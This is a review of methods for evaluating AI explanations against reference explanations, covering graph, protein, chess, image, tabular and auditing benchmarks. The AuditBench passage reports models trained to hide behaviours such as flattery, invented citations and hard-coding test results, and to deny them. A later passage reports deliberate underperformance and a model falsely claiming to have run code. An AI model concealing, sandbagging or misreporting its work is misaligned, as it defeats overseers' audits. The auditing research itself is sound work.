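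In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found a second correct explanation in three of the four artificial benchmarks they examined. In one benchmark, some graphs contain a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) and the others contain a ring of five nodes. The reference explanation marks the nodes in the house or ring. But a house has six edges and a ring has five, so nodes in the graphs with houses have slightly more connections on average (2.08 versus 2). A network can classify every graph correctly from this average alone. To represent this strategy, Fontanesi and colleagues made a second reference that marks the nodes with more than three connections.

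They trained three types of network, called GESN, GIN and GC, and all of them classified every graph correctly. They then used AUROC to score how well the explanations ranked the marked nodes above the others. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Network | Explainability method | Original reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.0 |
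| House or ring | GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| Grid or no grid | GESN | CAM | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| Grid or no grid | GC | CAM | 1.0 | 0.731 |

CAM scores each node by its contribution to the network's output. An evaluator with only the original reference would have concluded that the methods worked imperfectly on GESN. The perfect scores against the second reference suggest that the methods worked and that GESN had learned the other strategy.

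Fontanesi and colleagues developed the second reference partly by looking at the explanations they later scored against it, so we should expect the scores to improve somewhat. We also can't always tell from the scores which strategy a network uses. On a third benchmark, CAM's explanations of GIN matched the original reference better, while those from integrated gradients matched the second one perfectly. It would be more direct to test the network on new graphs for which the two strategies give different answers, such as a highly connected graph without a house.

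One response is to collect several references and score an explanation by its best match. This is reasonable for explaining why an answer is correct, as in the science exam, but less so for explaining why a network gave that answer. If the network relied entirely on the house, an explanation that highlights well-connected nodes would still get full marks for describing a strategy the network didn't use. Each additional reference also gives a wrong explanation another chance to match.

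In *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), experts make the comparison instead. The benchmark contains 197 claims in materials science, such as that a certain alloy has been made and is superconducting. An expert has rated how feasible each claim is and written an explanation. AI systems do the same task, and experts grade their explanations for correctness and completeness on five-point scales. The grader compares a system's explanation with the expert's if the two are compatible, and otherwise with an imagined ideal version of the system's own explanation.

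The standard of completeness depends on the type of claim. One good reason is enough to show that something is infeasible, but an explanation of why something is feasible has to cover every crucial point. In the loan example, both notices would be complete by the first standard if the lender refused everyone who scored 4 or more. Short history and high utilization score 4 on their own, and delinquency and inquiries score 5.5.

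This method can give credit to an explanation that nobody expected, but it relies heavily on the graders, who may imagine different ideals. Even when the experts rated feasibility, their weighted kappa was only 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.74 after the people who wrote the disputed claims revised them. Costello and colleagues also found that experts often wrote claims so specialised that others in the same subfield would have struggled to assess them.

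SFBench requires a date for the experts' assessments, because new technology can make an infeasible claim feasible. A date would be useful for any reference based on prior knowledge, since the same explanation might get a different score a year later.

### Apparent errors in a protein model

An explanation can appear wrong because the reference it is checked against is incomplete. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. It used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features and compared these with 433 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, but the concepts covered less than 20% of the features.

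One feature responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in some proteins. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated this feature had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Standard scoring would count the exception as a false positive, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix pattern for it. Simon and Zou found a similar case with a feature for a larger structure called a peptidase S1 domain. They also used a third feature to propose binding sites that Swiss-Prot doesn't list, but said confirming these would take further work.

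Simon and Zou conclude that false positives often indicate missing annotations. Their examples are weak evidence that this happens often, because they selected the examples and did not report how many other false positives were real errors. Both confirmed cases also came from an existing database, so Swiss-Prot lacked information that biologists already had. InterPro shows that the pattern is somewhere in the protein, which doesn't prove that the feature responded to the right position.

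An unlabelled match is more likely to be a missing label if the feature is reliable. Suppose that 2% of real Nudix patterns have no label. If 99.9% of a feature's matches are real, about 95% of its unlabelled matches will be missing labels. If only 60% of its matches are real, the figure falls to about 3%. The Nudix feature had just one unlabelled match, so that match was plausibly a missing label, but we can't draw the same conclusion about features that match their concept loosely.

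Swiss-Prot was useful as a reference despite its gaps. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained autoencoders on the result, none of the features matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The labels were equally incomplete for the original and shuffled models, so missing labels can't explain why 2,548 features matched concepts in the original model and none did in the shuffled one.

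The reference also needed adjusting because its annotations were much broader than some of the features. One feature responds to two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never responded in the wrong place, but its recall was 0.011 when calculated by amino acid. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, which raised it to 1 because the feature had responded in every domain of that type in the test set.

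### Chess ideas that grandmasters missed

Unfamiliar ideas are easier to judge in chess, because computers already play much better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, and represented each one as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the line of play AlphaZero chooses from those it rejects.

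They removed the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, which were 97.6% of the total. They then removed 27.1% of the rest for not being novel enough. A concept counted as novel if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

In one position, a grandmaster chose a natural move that developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defence of Black's king. Its planned line later gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. An evaluator who compared the plan with accepted chess principles would probably have marked it as a mistake.

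Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn such concepts. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

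The result is promising but uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, and the experiment could not rule this out because it had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. In the earlier test on weaker versions of AlphaZero, the versions trained on examples of a concept learned more than those trained on random positions.

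If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the examples taught them something about how AlphaZero plays, because they could predict its moves in positions they hadn't seen. Comparing the concepts with existing chess knowledge could not have shown this.

### Is this kind of evaluation feasible?

*Zorro*, a 2021 paper that introduces an explainability method for graph networks, compares collecting a reference explanation to asking a model what it was thinking, and calls this "an impossibility and hence a dilemma". Yang and colleagues also consider a common reference impractical, but their reason is that different users want different explanations.

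These are good arguments against a complete reference that would work for every purpose. But evaluation is infeasible only if we can't establish even part of what a model relies on, which is rarely true when we can run the model. For example, a loan officer who has never seen the formula can remove the inquiries from an application and see the score fall by 2.5.

A more moderate view is that prior knowledge can refute an explanation but not confirm it. Refutation requires that the recorded facts are true of the model and that the explanation is presented as complete. If we know that utilization affects the score, an explanation presented as a full list of relevant features is wrong if it leaves out utilization. A notice that gives only two reasons isn't presented as complete, so the omission doesn't refute it. Nor is an explanation refuted because it cites a feature missing from our list,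 since we don't know whether that feature is irrelevant.

Incomplete prior knowledge can still provide evidence for an explanation, so the claim that it can't confirm one is too strong. Suppose the explanation with 20 features had 1,000 to choose from. A random choice of 20 would include 0.2 of the 10 known features on average, and the chance of including at least 6 would be less than one in 100 million. Finding 6 is very strong evidence that the method isn't choosing features at random, although it doesn't confirm any of the 14 unlisted features.

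The most optimistic view is that evaluation is feasible if we add the right information. One possibility is to find known negatives, features that we know don't matter. Just one known negative among the 20 would lower the maximum precision from 1 to 0.95. A random sample of negatives would be more informative. Suppose there are 100 candidate features, and we have a random sample of 15 that don't matter as well as our random sample of 10 that do. If the explanation includes 6 of the 10 and 1 of the 15, we can estimate the number of true features, T, from the number reported:

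20 = (6/10) × T + (1/15) × (100 − T)

This gives T = 25 and a precision of 0.75, and we didn't have to know the total beforehand.

Good negatives are hard to find. Someone has to have tested the feature and found no effect, so its absence from a database isn't enough. The sample also has to include features that could fool a method, unlike an applicant's reference number, which a method can easily avoid naming. Even when it is well established that a feature has no effect in the world, the model may still use it, as with age in the blood pressure example.

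Graded relevance allows an evaluator to give some credit for optional details and more for essential facts, as the science teachers' ratings did. Raters must agree on where one grade ends and the next begins, and the teachers gave the same rating only 61% of the time, though most disagreements were by one grade. Grading also doesn't solve the problem of unrated facts. If we count them as zero, we are using standard scoring. If we ignore them and have no negatives, every explanation with at least one known fact gets a perfect score.

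Follow-up experiments need fewer assumptions about how the existing knowledge came about. Suppose we pick 7 of the 14 unlisted features at random, test them, and find that 4 matter. We now know that at least 10 of the 20 are correct and at least 3 are wrong, so the precision is between 0.50 and 0.85. If the same share of the untested features matter, it is about 0.70. It makes no difference whether earlier researchers preferred strong effects, because we chose the sample at random. Testing only the most promising features could produce discoveries but would exaggerate the precision. The tests also have to be feasible, and reliable enough that a negative result is good evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

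The experiment must also match the question. Simon and Zou found several features that respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it appears at every third position. When they artificially activated these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. This is evidence that the model uses the pattern. Finding out whether their proposed binding sites bind anything would take a laboratory experiment, but the feature could be faithful to the model even if they don't.

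## Can a correct explanation be built in advance?

Researchers can use experiments to fill gaps in what they know about a model, or they can build a case where they know the correct explanation from the start. They can write a model whose reasoning anyone can read, generate data in which only chosen features predict the label, or train a known behaviour into an existing model. They then apply an explainability method and check whether it identifies what they built in.

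### Models we can read

The most direct approach is to choose a transparent model, one with a readable formula or set of rules, run the explainability method on it, and compare the explanation with the formula or rules. The catalogue from DFKI lists linear models, decision trees, additive models and small networks with hand-set weights as typical choices. The loan model would also work. An explanation that attributed any of the model's output to the applicant's postcode would be wrong, because the formula doesn't contain it.

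*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) uses additive models, which sum separate effects to get their output. Each effect can involve one or more features. The loan model has three effects (4HU, 3D and 2.5Q), which contribute 4, 3 and 2.5 for our applicant.

Most explainability methods give H and U separate scores, which we can't compare directly with a joint contribution of 4. The framework handles this with an algorithm called MatchEffects:

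1. Link each effect in the model to each effect in the explanation that shares a feature with it.
2. Put all effects that are linked, directly or through others, into one group.
3. Compare the total contribution of each group in the model and in the explanation.

H and U fall into one group, with a true total of 4. Shapley values match that total (2 + 2 = 4), but one-at-a-time removal gives 4 + 4 = 8. A method that gave H 100 and U −96 would also match the total, so Carmichael and Scheirer add a score from 0 to 1 for how well the features in the linked effects overlap. Both loan explanations get 0.83, because neither reports HU as a single effect.

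They tested five methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas and on transparent models trained on real data about house prices, defendants, credit applicants and handwritten digits. Explanations generally got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. SHAP did best. On the real tabular data, its average cosine distance from the correct contributions was at most 0.003, where 0 is perfect, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

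However, SHAP had an advantage. Shapley values within a group always add up to the group's contribution relative to the baseline, and the framework converts SHAP's numbers to account for the baseline. Exact Shapley values would therefore score perfectly on all of these models, so SHAP's errors measure only how well it estimated those values.

The framework also showed that an explanation can be accurate overall but wrong about individual features. An additive explanation's contributions should sum to roughly the model's output, so one measure of its accuracy is how closely the sum matches the output. An explanation that attributed all 9.5 points to delinquency would match our applicant's score exactly but get every feature's contribution wrong. Across seven combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between a method's accuracy on this measure and the correctness of its contributions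 ranged from 0.2 to 1.

Such errors could mislead someone checking a network for discrimination. One network predicted house prices partly from the proportion of Black residents in each town. The explanation method MAPLE failed to detect this effect, and LIME recovered only its average size.

### A network with hand-set weights

Transparent models tend to be much simpler than the networks people want to explain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) narrowed this gap by setting the weights of a 17-layer image network by hand in *AttributionLab*. The network finds the most common colour among the patches in a picture. Its early layers contain a detector for each colour, which outputs 1 for a pixel if the red, green and blue values all match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matches. Every pixel in the patches therefore affects the output, and pixels of the same colour count equally.

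DeepSHAP, one of the methods tested, highlighted the correct pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were close together and had similar colours. We can be sure this is a mistake only because we know what the network does.

Zhang and colleagues point out that such a test can show that a method is unfaithful but can't establish that it is faithful. If a method is claimed to work for a whole class of models, getting one of them wrong disproves the claim, but getting one right doesn't guarantee that it will get the rest right. Carmichael and Scheirer give the same caveat about their framework.

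Even a failure on the built network counts less against an explanation method if that network is unusual. The colour detector, for example, switches off if any of the three colour values changes by one on a scale from 0 to 255. A gradient-based method might struggle with such an abrupt response but still do well on a network that responds more smoothly.

### Synthetic data and unintended solutions

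A more common approach is to build the data and train an ordinary model on it. The evaluator chooses a rule, generates examples labelled by that rule, and treats the features in the rule as the reference explanation for the trained model. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* (Amiri, Weber and colleagues, 2020) evaluates LIME this way, using data generated from equations. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) uses tables with 48 features and records which rule produced each row's label, so the reference can differ from row to row.

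The reference describes the rule, but the trained model may have learned another strategy, as one network apparently did with the graphs of houses and rings.

In another example, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while using only the objects at the edge. Low accuracy is also a problem, because a model that predicts badly can't have fully learned the rule that serves as the reference. Moustafa nevertheless included datasets on which a standard model performed worst, in order to cover a range of difficulty.

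Evaluators can't establish that a reference explanation is correct by comparing it with another explainability method's output. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) presents a synthetic image reference as correct because it closely matched LIME's explanations. That reference can't serve as an independent test of LIME, and any errors LIME made might have gone unnoticed.

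### Checking that the model uses the intended feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to make high accuracy informative. Suppose we want a model that detects cancer in X-rays by a watermark:

1. Keep each image's original label with probability r, and otherwise flip it.
2. Add the watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer".
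3. Train a model on the altered images and measure its accuracy on new ones.

After the first step, the medical features can predict the new label with an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.8, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 80%. It could score higher by luck, but its chance of reaching 90% on 200 test images is only about one in 10,000. If r is 0.5, the medical features are useless, so any accuracy reliably above 50% has to come from the watermark.

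This check must also allow for evidence in places without a watermark. If "cancer" images have a watermark at the top and the others have one at the bottom, a model can recognise the second group by the absence of a mark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attributions to either position as correct.

Zhou and colleagues used these ideas to criticise earlier benchmarks. One benchmark paired dogs and birds with distinctive backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. But when they trained a model on this dataset, it could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models for which the relative importance of objects and backgrounds was supposed to be known. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model could ignore an object that predicts the label if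 the background predicts it perfectly.

For their own test, they trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species after randomising the labels (r = 0.5) and altering part of the images in one class, for example by blurring, brightening or watermarking it. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, none of the five attribution methods consistently concentrated its scores on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected if the scores were spread at random.

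Some of the other 31% may have been correct. A network can recognise a brightened area more easily by comparing it with its surroundings, so it might use pixels outside the area as suppressor variables. The accuracy check proves that the network uses the brightened area, but not that it uses only that area.

### Removing parts of a bird

Another solution is to take the reference from the trained model's behaviour instead of the rule behind the data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can generate the same bird without its beak and measure how far the model's score for that species falls. They treat the fall as the beak's true importance. If the model has learned to ignore beaks, this reference value will be about zero.

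The training data also include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble pictures the model was trained on. If the remaining parts fit several species, the model learns to treat all of those species as possible answers.

Hesse and colleagues score an explanation by first adding up its attributions within each part of the bird. One of their scores is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between these totals and the measured falls, so 1 means perfect correlation and 0.5 means none. Other scores include pass-or-fail versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and a test of whether explanations for two species highlight the parts that belong to each.

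Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explainability methods. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any of the networks. The methods tended to find the important areas, but all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest either that the methods don't convey relative importance reliably or that a heat map is too simple to describe these networks.

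A third possibility is that the networks combine parts. The ranking test removes one part at a time, which assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that the model processes each part separately.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to three other kinds of data. In each, a component's importance is the model's output for the original input minus its output after a controlled change.

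| Data | What the model sees | The controlled change | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary images | Black-and-white silhouettes of FunnyBirds | Erase one part of the bird | 0.89 |
| Time series | The distance from the silhouette's centre to each point along its outline | Erase one part of the bird, then convert the new outline using the same centre | 0.63 |
| Tables | Three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01 | Lower one number by one step | 0.98 |

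Three of the 50 species had to be removed because they differed from others only in colour. The reference describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right, so the low score for time series doesn't invalidate it.

They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which applies Shapley values to stretches of a time series. RISE covers random parts of the input and records how the output changes. LORE learns decision rules from artificial examples similar to the input. Three measures compare the explanations with the reference:

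- SIM adds up the smaller of the two importance values at each position, after scaling both explanations to the same total. A perfect match scores 1.
- AUC measures how well an explanation separates important positions from random ones, with 0.5 as chance.
- KL divergence is 0 for a perfect match and rises sharply when an explanation gives almost no importance to something that matters.

| Method | Images: SIM | Images: AUC | Images: KL | Time series: SIM | Time series: AUC | Time series: KL | Tables: SIM | Tables: KL |
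|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 | 0.560 | 3.806 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 | – | – | – | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 | – | – | – | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 | – | – | – | 0.642 | 1.983 |
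| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 | – | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 | – | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.784 | 1.204 |

On images, LIME is the worst method by SIM and the best by the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into regions, which keeps importance off the background but doesn't ensure that it falls on the right parts of the bird. The reference explanation also gives every pixel in a part the same importance. If the network used only the edge of a wing, a method that correctly highlighted only that edge would be penalized.

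RISE was best on time series by all three measures. KernelSHAP did extremely badly, probably in part because it treated each time point as a separate feature, and there were up to 1,251 of them.

The gradient's near-perfect result on tables has a simple explanation. The reference measures the effect of lowering a number by 0.01, and the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so they are almost the same calculation. The label in this dataset is "yes" if

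0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

For an input with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, x₁ adds more than six times as much to the sum as x₂ does, relative to a baseline of zero. But the sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum only about a third as much as lowering x₂ by one step. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP all used a baseline of zero here, so they should rank x₁ first, while the reference ranks x₂ first. So their lower scores don't show that they describe the network less accurately.

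### Dividing a known interaction

This problem remains even when we know the whole function, as we do with the loan model. The model's formula is the same in every row below, but the references differ.

| Reference and measure | Perfect score | Shapley values | One-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the features in the formula, scored by precision and recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total contribution of each group, as in Carmichael and Scheirer, scored by Euclidean distance | 0 | 0 | 4 |
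| Effect of removing each feature alone, scored by rank as in Hesse and colleagues | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Effect of lowering each feature alone, scored by SIM as in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

Shapley values would get nearly the worst possible score on a benchmark that removes one feature at a time, but a perfect score on one based on additive contributions. So even with a purpose-built model, a benchmark can fairly compare only methods designed to answer the same question.

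### Planted behaviours in language models

Nobody can write a large language model's weights by hand, but researchers can train a behaviour into the model and ask investigators to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They trained some versions on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it, then trained all of them not to admit to the behaviour. They confirmed that every version showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model.

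The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most of the tests, use one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, which used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools helped less. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

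Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although they were useful in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. With each of two prompt-generating tools, the agent succeeded 15 times in 16 on the same model.

These results measure how useful a tool is to a particular investigator more than how faithful its output is. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. The scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a tool that produces nine false leads and one true one can get full marks. The original model also had quirks of its own, and an agent that reported one of those would get no credit for a real discovery.

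Human investigators have had mixed results in similar exercises. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams in one 2025 study found a hidden objective. In another 2025 study, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

### From built cases to natural models

Rankings of methods on built cases are useful mainly if they also hold for models that weren't built to test explanations. They don't always hold from one built case to another. On FunnyBirds, the order of the methods changed when Hesse and colleagues switched to a different network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report results for five methods on both images and tables, which gives ten pairs of methods to compare. By SIM, seven pairs are in the same order for both kinds of data. By KL divergence, nine are in the opposite order, and LIME falls from first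 to last.

Planted behaviours have the same problem. Tools that helped with models trained on documents often didn't help with models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour that emerged on its own.

Hesse and colleagues, however, think their findings translate well to real images, mainly because they match earlier results. For example, they tested ProtoPNet, a network whose explanations match part of a picture to a similar part of a training image. Only 510 of 1,000 such matches involved the same part of the bird, and participants in an earlier study had also often found that ProtoPNet's similarities made little sense. But the finding that ignoring the signs of integrated gradients slightly worsens the overall score contradicts earlier tests on individual pixels.

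Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) present a more direct test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method looks for hidden behaviours rather than explaining outputs. They train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model learns the behaviour almost as well as it would with all of those weights available, they take this as a sign that the behaviour was already there. The method distinguished models with planted behaviours from similar models without them, including seven from AuditBench.

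Kane and colleagues then tried their method on behaviours that nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights available, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours. This is encouraging, although the model may have scored 0% on the other two because its developers trained it specifically against them. They also did not compare their method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

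A lender could reduce the gap for feature attributions by building a test case from its own data. It could randomise the labels of past applications, add a column that predicts the new labels, and train the type of model it normally uses. An attribution method that fails to find the column would be a poor choice for the lender's real model. Finding the column shows only that the method can detect a single strong feature, so the lender would need a second test with a planted interaction to learn how the method treats a combination like short history and high utilisation.

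## Can explanations be judged without a reference explanation?

A test case built with a known answer can expose a bad explainability method, but the lender also has to judge explanations of the model it actually uses, which has no known answer to compare them with. Evaluators can still check whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior, whether it would look the same for a random model, and whether people make better decisions with it.

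### Predicting the output from the named features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score called AXE, based on three principles:

1. Local contextualization: the score should not always favour the same explanation for every input.
2. Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for every model.
3. On-manifold evaluation: it should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

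They argue that comparing explanations with a linear model's coefficients violates the first two principles. Whether the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01, any explanation with positive scores for both features and a higher score for the first gets a perfect result on measures such as rank agreement. This is a good objection to measures that use only order and sign, but Euclidean distance would distinguish the two models. Perturbation criteria such as PGI violate the third principle because they run the model on altered inputs.

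AXE uses only real inputs and works as follows:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for an input.
2. Ignore all the other columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k inputs that are closest on the remaining columns.
4. Predict the model's output from its outputs for those neighbours, and check the prediction.

The score for a method is its accuracy over the whole dataset. (Anyone who uses a single neighbour should exclude the input itself, which the published steps don't mention. Otherwise it would usually be its own nearest neighbour and the prediction would be right whatever the explanation.)

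In one example, a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four methods gave conflicting explanations. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP's explanation scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful of the four for predicting the model's behaviour.

The same idea applies to the two loan notices. Suppose all 16 combinations of the four problems are equally common. For the notice that lists delinquency and inquiries, the neighbours are all applicants with those two problems, and the notice's score for our applicant is the share of them that the lender refuses.

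| The lender refuses scores of at least | Delinquency and inquiries (Shapley) | Short history and high utilization (one-at-a-time removal) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The notices tie at the first cutoff, the Shapley notice scores higher at the second, and the other scores higher at the third. It is reasonable for the cutoff to matter, since AXE explains the decision and not the score. But the results also depend on who applies. If most people with a short history and high utilization also had many recent inquiries, the second notice would score better at a cutoff of 5, even though the lender would treat every applicant as before.

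### Predictive features and features the model uses

A feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If high utilization always occurs together with having several cards at their limit, AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names either one, even if the model uses only the other. A model can also use a suppressor variable that doesn't predict the output by itself, so an explanation that ranks it first would score badly when n is 1.

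This limits what AXE can do with Rashomon sets, which are sets of similarly accurate models. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a good evaluation should favour different explanations for models that make similar predictions by different mechanisms. But AXE uses only a model's outputs on the dataset. If two models make the same decision as each other for every applicant in the data, AXE must give any explanation the same score for both, even if one model uses utilization and the other uses the number of cards.

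AXE is still useful to someone who cares more about the pattern of a model's decisions than about how the model makes them. For example, a regulator who learned that sex predicts nearly all of a lender's refusals would want to investigate, even if sex was not an input to the model.

### Explanations that hide a protected attribute

The 2026 paper reports that AXE has a 100% success rate at detecting explanations that hide a model's use of a protected attribute. The models tested come from the attack by Slack and colleagues, which causes LIME and SHAP to assign importance to an irrelevant "foil" feature instead.

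Rawal and colleagues tested ten such setups, using data on German loan applicants, criminal defendants and crime in American communities. These results also appeared in the 2025 paper. In each setup, they wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected attribute as most important and others naming a foil. AXE gave explanations naming the protected attribute scores of 0.955 to 1.000 and those naming a foil 0.68 to 0.77, so the true explanation scored higher all ten times. PGI failed in three setups and PGU, the related criterion for unimportant features, in seven. This supports their argument that a criterion based on altered inputs can fail under the same manipulation as the explainability method it is used to check.

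However, the test was easy for AXE because each model decided real cases using the protected attribute alone, so that attribute predicted the output almost perfectly. A lender whose model gave the attribute a small weight among 20 other features would be harder to catch.

AXE also ranked the true explanation above the false one only because someone had supplied both. An auditor who had just the false explanation would see a score of about 0.7, which doesn't look alarming. Useless features can score that well when one output is much more common than the other. If a model refuses 80% of applicants and an explanation names a feature unrelated to the decision, predicting from the majority of five neighbours would be right about 77% of the time. To detect the deception, the auditor would have to score the protected attribute separately, and would then no longer need the lender's explanation.

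### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

AXE does not test the model in new situations. A stricter test is to use an explanation to predict what the model would do in a new situation, then run the model to check.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind from Crafter, a computer game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three models to play it with different preferences. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios consists of a model, a game state and a question such as "When will the model sleep?".

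A language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction describes a change to the game state and the action the game-playing model should then take if the explanation is right. The researchers make these changes and run the game-playing model. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that match the model's actions, so the language model doesn't grade the explanation.

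| Source of the explanation | Share of predictions that came true | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explainability methods | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without any explainability tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools and a fixed workflow | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus a step to reconsider the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus a step to test each claim (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

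The language model wrote fluent explanations with or without tools, but most predictions made from them were wrong. Asking it to reconsider its draft made almost no difference. FAX, the method Kim and colleagues propose, did much better because it splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the game-playing model. To test the claim that the player acted because it had iron, for example, FAX removes the iron and checks whether the action changes.

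FAX has an advantage in this comparison because it checks its claims in much the same way that the benchmark scores them. This is fair, since a claim about behaviour should pass such a check. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test another method with the same number of extra model runs that weren't directed at particular claims. They also point out that each explanation gets its own tests, which may be easier if it makes a few simple claims. The score of 0.46 therefore doesn't mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true.

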